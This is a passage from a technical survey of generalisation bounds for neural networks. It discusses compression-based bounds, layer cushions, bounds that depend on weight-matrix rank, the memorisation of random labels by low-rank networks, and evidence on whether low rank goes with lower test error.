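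The family may include fixed numbers chosen before training, such as the initial weights W_0, in which case only the change W − W_0 has to be compressible. This suits networks in which training adds a few directions to a full-rank W_0, as the first gradient steps do.

### Why the bound first covers only the compressed network

The argument shows that g has low error, but g only has to resemble f on the training inputs. The two could differ on new inputs, and the bound would then give no guarantee for f.

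Truncation based on the worst-case bound avoids this problem, because it keeps the outputs of f and g within γ of each other for every input of length up to B. If f misclassifies a new input, g has a margin of at most γ on that input. The same argument therefore bounds the error of f, with 2γ in place of γ for the training margins.

Worst-case guarantees give loose bounds for deep networks, because the worst-case change in output grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms. For a 19-layer image network, Arora and colleagues found that the best earlier norm-based bound gave a complexity of about 10¹⁵, far more than the number of parameters. They therefore based their compression on how the layers respond to the training inputs.

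Their main quantity is the layer cushion. For the first layer, it is the smallest value of

‖Wx‖ / (‖W‖_F ‖x‖)

over the training inputs. If one adds Gaussian noise to x, the inverse square of this ratio gives the average squared change in Wx relative to ‖Wx‖², when the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation ‖x‖. It is never below the stable rank, and it equals the stable rank only if x points along the leading singular direction. For the matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, it is 1.99 for an input along the leading direction and 199 for an input perpendicular to it. A low stable rank therefore makes a layer robust only if the inputs lie along its leading directions.

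To compress a layer with weight matrix W, Arora and colleagues fix a set of random matrices with entries 1 and −1, and store only the inner product of W with each one. The average of the random matrices, weighted by these inner products, approximates W with an error that behaves like Gaussian noise. A large cushion reduces the number of inner products needed.

The constants matter a great deal for two-layer networks. With 1,000 neurons, 60,000 examples and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem's count for the first layer is at least 6.7 million numbers, even if the stable rank is one. W itself has only 784,000 entries. Arora and colleagues left out constants, logarithms and factors of depth when they evaluated their bound. With these omitted, one late layer of the 19-layer network needed about 1% of its 2.4 million parameters, but an early layer needed almost six times as many as it had.

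Arora and colleagues trained two AlexNets on CIFAR-10, one with the real labels and one with the labels shuffled. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but validation accuracy was 77% with real labels and 10% with shuffled labels. The network trained on real labels had larger cushions.

### Carrying the bound back to the original network

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, extended compression bounds from the compressed network g to the original network f. They split the generalisation gap of f into the gap of g and the difference between the two gaps. The gap of g is small because g comes from a small family of networks. The difference depends on f − g, which is small on the training inputs, so the main task is to show that f − g is also small on new inputs.

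With high probability, the average of (f − g)² on new data is at most twice its average on the training data, plus a term that depends on how rich the set of possible differences f − g is. The proof uses local Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions of limited average size can correlate with random signs. Functions that are small on average can correlate with them only weakly.

The bound for f allows a coarser compression than the bound for g, because it divides the distance between f and g on the training data by √n, while the bound for g includes that distance in full. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) gives another framework that extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network.

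To use their result, Suzuki and colleagues assume that the singular values of every weight matrix satisfy

s_j ≤ V j^(−α), with α > 1/2.

The condition on α makes the sum of the squared singular values finite, so for fixed V the Frobenius norm stays bounded however wide the network is. Truncating to rank r leaves a spectral-norm error of at most V r^(−α). A larger r reduces this error but enlarges the family that contains g.

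For a two-layer network whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most R, and whose inputs have length at most B, the best compromise gives a gap of order

√((m + d) · (4VRB)^(1/α) · log n / n).

This is the main term when the outputs are bounded and the loss has slope at most one. The factor (4VRB)^(1/α) is the rank at which the bound on the truncation error falls to 1/4. If 4VRB = 100, this rank is 10 for α = 2, 100 for α = 1 and about 2,150 for α = 0.6. The number of adjustable directions therefore depends strongly on how fast the singular values fall.

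For fixed V, R and α, the expression under the root grows with m + d, whereas the total number of parameters grows with md. But it still takes many examples to make the bound small. With 1,000 neurons, 784 inputs, 60,000 examples and an effective rank of 10, the main term is about 1.8 before constants.

The condition is also stricter than it looks, because any finite matrix satisfies it for a large enough V, but V may have to grow with the width. For a random matrix whose singular values are all of similar size, V grows like m^α if m and d are comparable, and the count in the bound is again of order md. If the whole spectrum follows a power law, α > 1/2 means that the eigenvalue density of WᵀW has an exponent below 2, outside the range of 2 to 6 usually associated with well-trained layers.

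Suzuki and colleagues obtain a weaker dependence on width if the hidden activations are also nearly low-rank. They assume that the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix fall like j^(−β), with β > 1. For α = 1 and β = 2, the main term under the root grows only like the total width to the power 2/3. The theorem assumes both decay rates and does not derive them from training.

### Two bounds that depend on rank

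Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, assume that each weight matrix has rank at most r and bounded spectral norm. For networks of any depth, with h neurons in the widest layer, their bound on the gap is of order

C^depth · (product of the spectral norms) · B · depth · r · √(h/n).

C is an unspecified constant from a theorem about random processes. Pinto and colleagues believe a better proof would remove its dependence on depth. Their main advance is that the factors of r no longer multiply across layers.

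This advantage does not help in two-layer networks with one output. There, the more detailed form of the theorem gives a gap of order C‖a‖s_1B√(rm/n). An earlier norm-based bound by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, which Pinto and colleagues use for comparison, is of order ‖a‖‖W‖_F B/√n. Since ‖W‖_F is at most √r · s_1, the older bound is smaller by a factor of at least about √m, even ignoring C.

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, allow W to be only approximately low-rank. They measure how close W is to low rank by the sum of s_i^p over its singular values s_i, for some p between 0 and 2. The sum is the rank at p = 0 and the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. The proof splits the singular values at a threshold. It handles the large ones, which form a low-rank matrix, by counting parameters, and the small ones, which form a matrix with a small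 norm, by a norm-based argument. The bound holds for all p at once, so one can choose the best p after training.

In the two-layer case, for inputs of length at most one, the first layer contributes

(s_1‖a‖)^(2p/(p+2)) · [sum of (s_i/s_1)^p]^(2/(p+2)) · (m + d)^(1 + p/(p+2))

to the number of examples needed, apart from constants and logarithms. At p = 0 this is r(m + d), the parameter count of a factorised W. The next table evaluates the expression for the 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, which has 10,000 entries.

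| p | Contribution if ‖a‖ = 0.1 | Contribution if ‖a‖ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 5,700 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The matrix has a stable rank of 1.99 in both cases, but the bound benefits from it only when the output weights are small.

| | Pinto and colleagues | Ledent and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on W | Exact rank at most r | Exact or approximate low rank |
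| Gap for two layers and one output | ‖a‖s_1B√(rm/n) | √(r(m + d)/n) at p = 0 |
| Effect of the norms | Multiply the bound | Only logarithmic at p = 0 |
| Omitted factors | A large constant for each layer | Constants and powers of logarithms |
| Evaluation on trained networks | None reported | MNIST and CIFAR-10, without the omitted factors |

For deeper networks with spectral norms near one, the number of examples required grows with r² times the width in Pinto and colleagues' bound, and with r times the width in Ledent and colleagues' bound. Ledent and colleagues estimate that C is at least 11.

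In their MNIST experiment, Ledent and colleagues varied the width from 300 to 700. Their bound grew more slowly than the competing ones, while the actual generalisation gap stayed about the same. They added four linear layers before each nonlinear hidden layer and used the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. Both choices encourage low rank, so the comparison favours bounds that exploit it. They acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless the bounds are aggressively optimised.

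The two-layer bound of Chen and colleagues has the same problem. For their MNIST network, with 32,768 neurons and 9,000 training images, the bound before constants is about 520 without the rank restriction and about 19 for a rank-one W. Low rank shrinks the bound by a factor of 27, but it is still too large to be informative.

Informative bounds exist for some two-layer networks. Ledent and colleagues cite one by Biggs and Guedj, which uses the Frobenius norms of the weight matrices instead of their rank. It covers only two smooth activation functions, and it replaces the training error with an average over randomly perturbed networks.

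### One direction is enough to fit random labels

Low rank does not prevent a network from memorising noise. Take n linearly independent inputs, which is possible only if n is at most d. For any labels y_i, the n equations v·x_i = y_i have a solution v, because v has d adjustable entries. The network

f(x) = max(0, v·x) − max(0, −v·x) = v·x

then fits every label exactly, with a W of rank one. If the labels are coin flips, its error on new data is 50%.

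Gradient flow also produces low-rank solutions of this kind. The theorem of Frei and colleagues on nearly orthogonal inputs holds for any labels, so a leaky ReLU network trained on random labels ends with a W of rank at most two. Its two directions still have 2d adjustable entries in total, and d is much larger than n.

When n exceeds d, biases allow a similar construction. A random direction v maps n distinct inputs to n distinct numbers v·x_i. Then n ReLU neurons that share the weight vector v but have different biases can form a piecewise linear function that fits any labels at these points. W still has rank one, but the network's width grows with n.

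Neither construction contradicts the parameter-counting bounds, which are informative only when n is much larger than r(m + d). The theorem of Frei and colleagues requires d to be at least of order n². No dataset can meet both conditions, so one cannot combine that theorem's guarantee of low rank with a parameter-counting guarantee of generalisation. The bound for SGD on multi-index targets does not have this conflict, because SGD brings W close to the principal subspace when there are many more examples than dimensions.

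### High rank does not rule out generalisation

A low-rank W is not necessary either. The lazy network that Morwani and colleagues trained on ImageNet features had a high effective rank but was about as accurate as the rich one. The CIFAR-10 networks of Frei and colleagues differed greatly in stable rank but hardly at all in test accuracy.

A small norm can explain generalisation even when W has high rank. For a linear model on fixed features, trained on n examples, the generalisation gap is at most of order (weight norm × feature length)/√n, however many features there are. A lazy network behaves like such a model, in which the weight vector is the change in the network's weights during training. That change can be small enough to limit the gap even if the initial weights W_0 keep the rank of W high.

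### Does lower rank go with lower test error?

In several experiments, rank and test performance change together, but most of these experiments vary something that affects both. Chen and colleagues found the smallest generalisation gap on MNIST at the strongest weight decay, where the stable rank was about one, but the training error also rose. Weight decay also shrinks the learned function, and a network whose output is nearly constant has a small gap regardless of what made it constant.

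Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, studied local rank, the average number of singular values above a threshold in the matrix of derivatives of a layer's responses with respect to the input. For the first layer's responses before the activation, this matrix is W. The local rank of every layer dropped late in training, both in three-layer fully connected networks trained on artificial data and in four-layer ones trained on MNIST.

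They also trained models with an objective that trades information about the input against information about the label. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, changing this balance both raised the local rank and lowered the accuracy. But it also changed the training objective, so these results do not show that the higher rank caused the lower accuracy.

The relation can also be weak or reversed. In the MNIST experiments of *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, a batch size of 64 produced more and larger outliers than a batch size of 256, but the accuracies were nearly the same (98.43% and 98.24%). In the quadratic networks studied by Defilippis and colleagues, more data raised the rank and lowered the error, because the extra directions the networks learned were part of the target.

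Truncation shows which directions a trained network needs, but not whether low rank helped it to generalise. A network that has memorised random labels with a rank-one W would also keep its training accuracy after truncation. Penalising rank during training comes closer to testing whether low rank helps. The penalties that Huh and colleagues tried on CIFAR-100, in networks with more than two layers, improved accuracy only slightly. The larger gain came from penalising the stable rank, which also changes the relative sizes of the singular values, so the gain may not come from using fewer directions.
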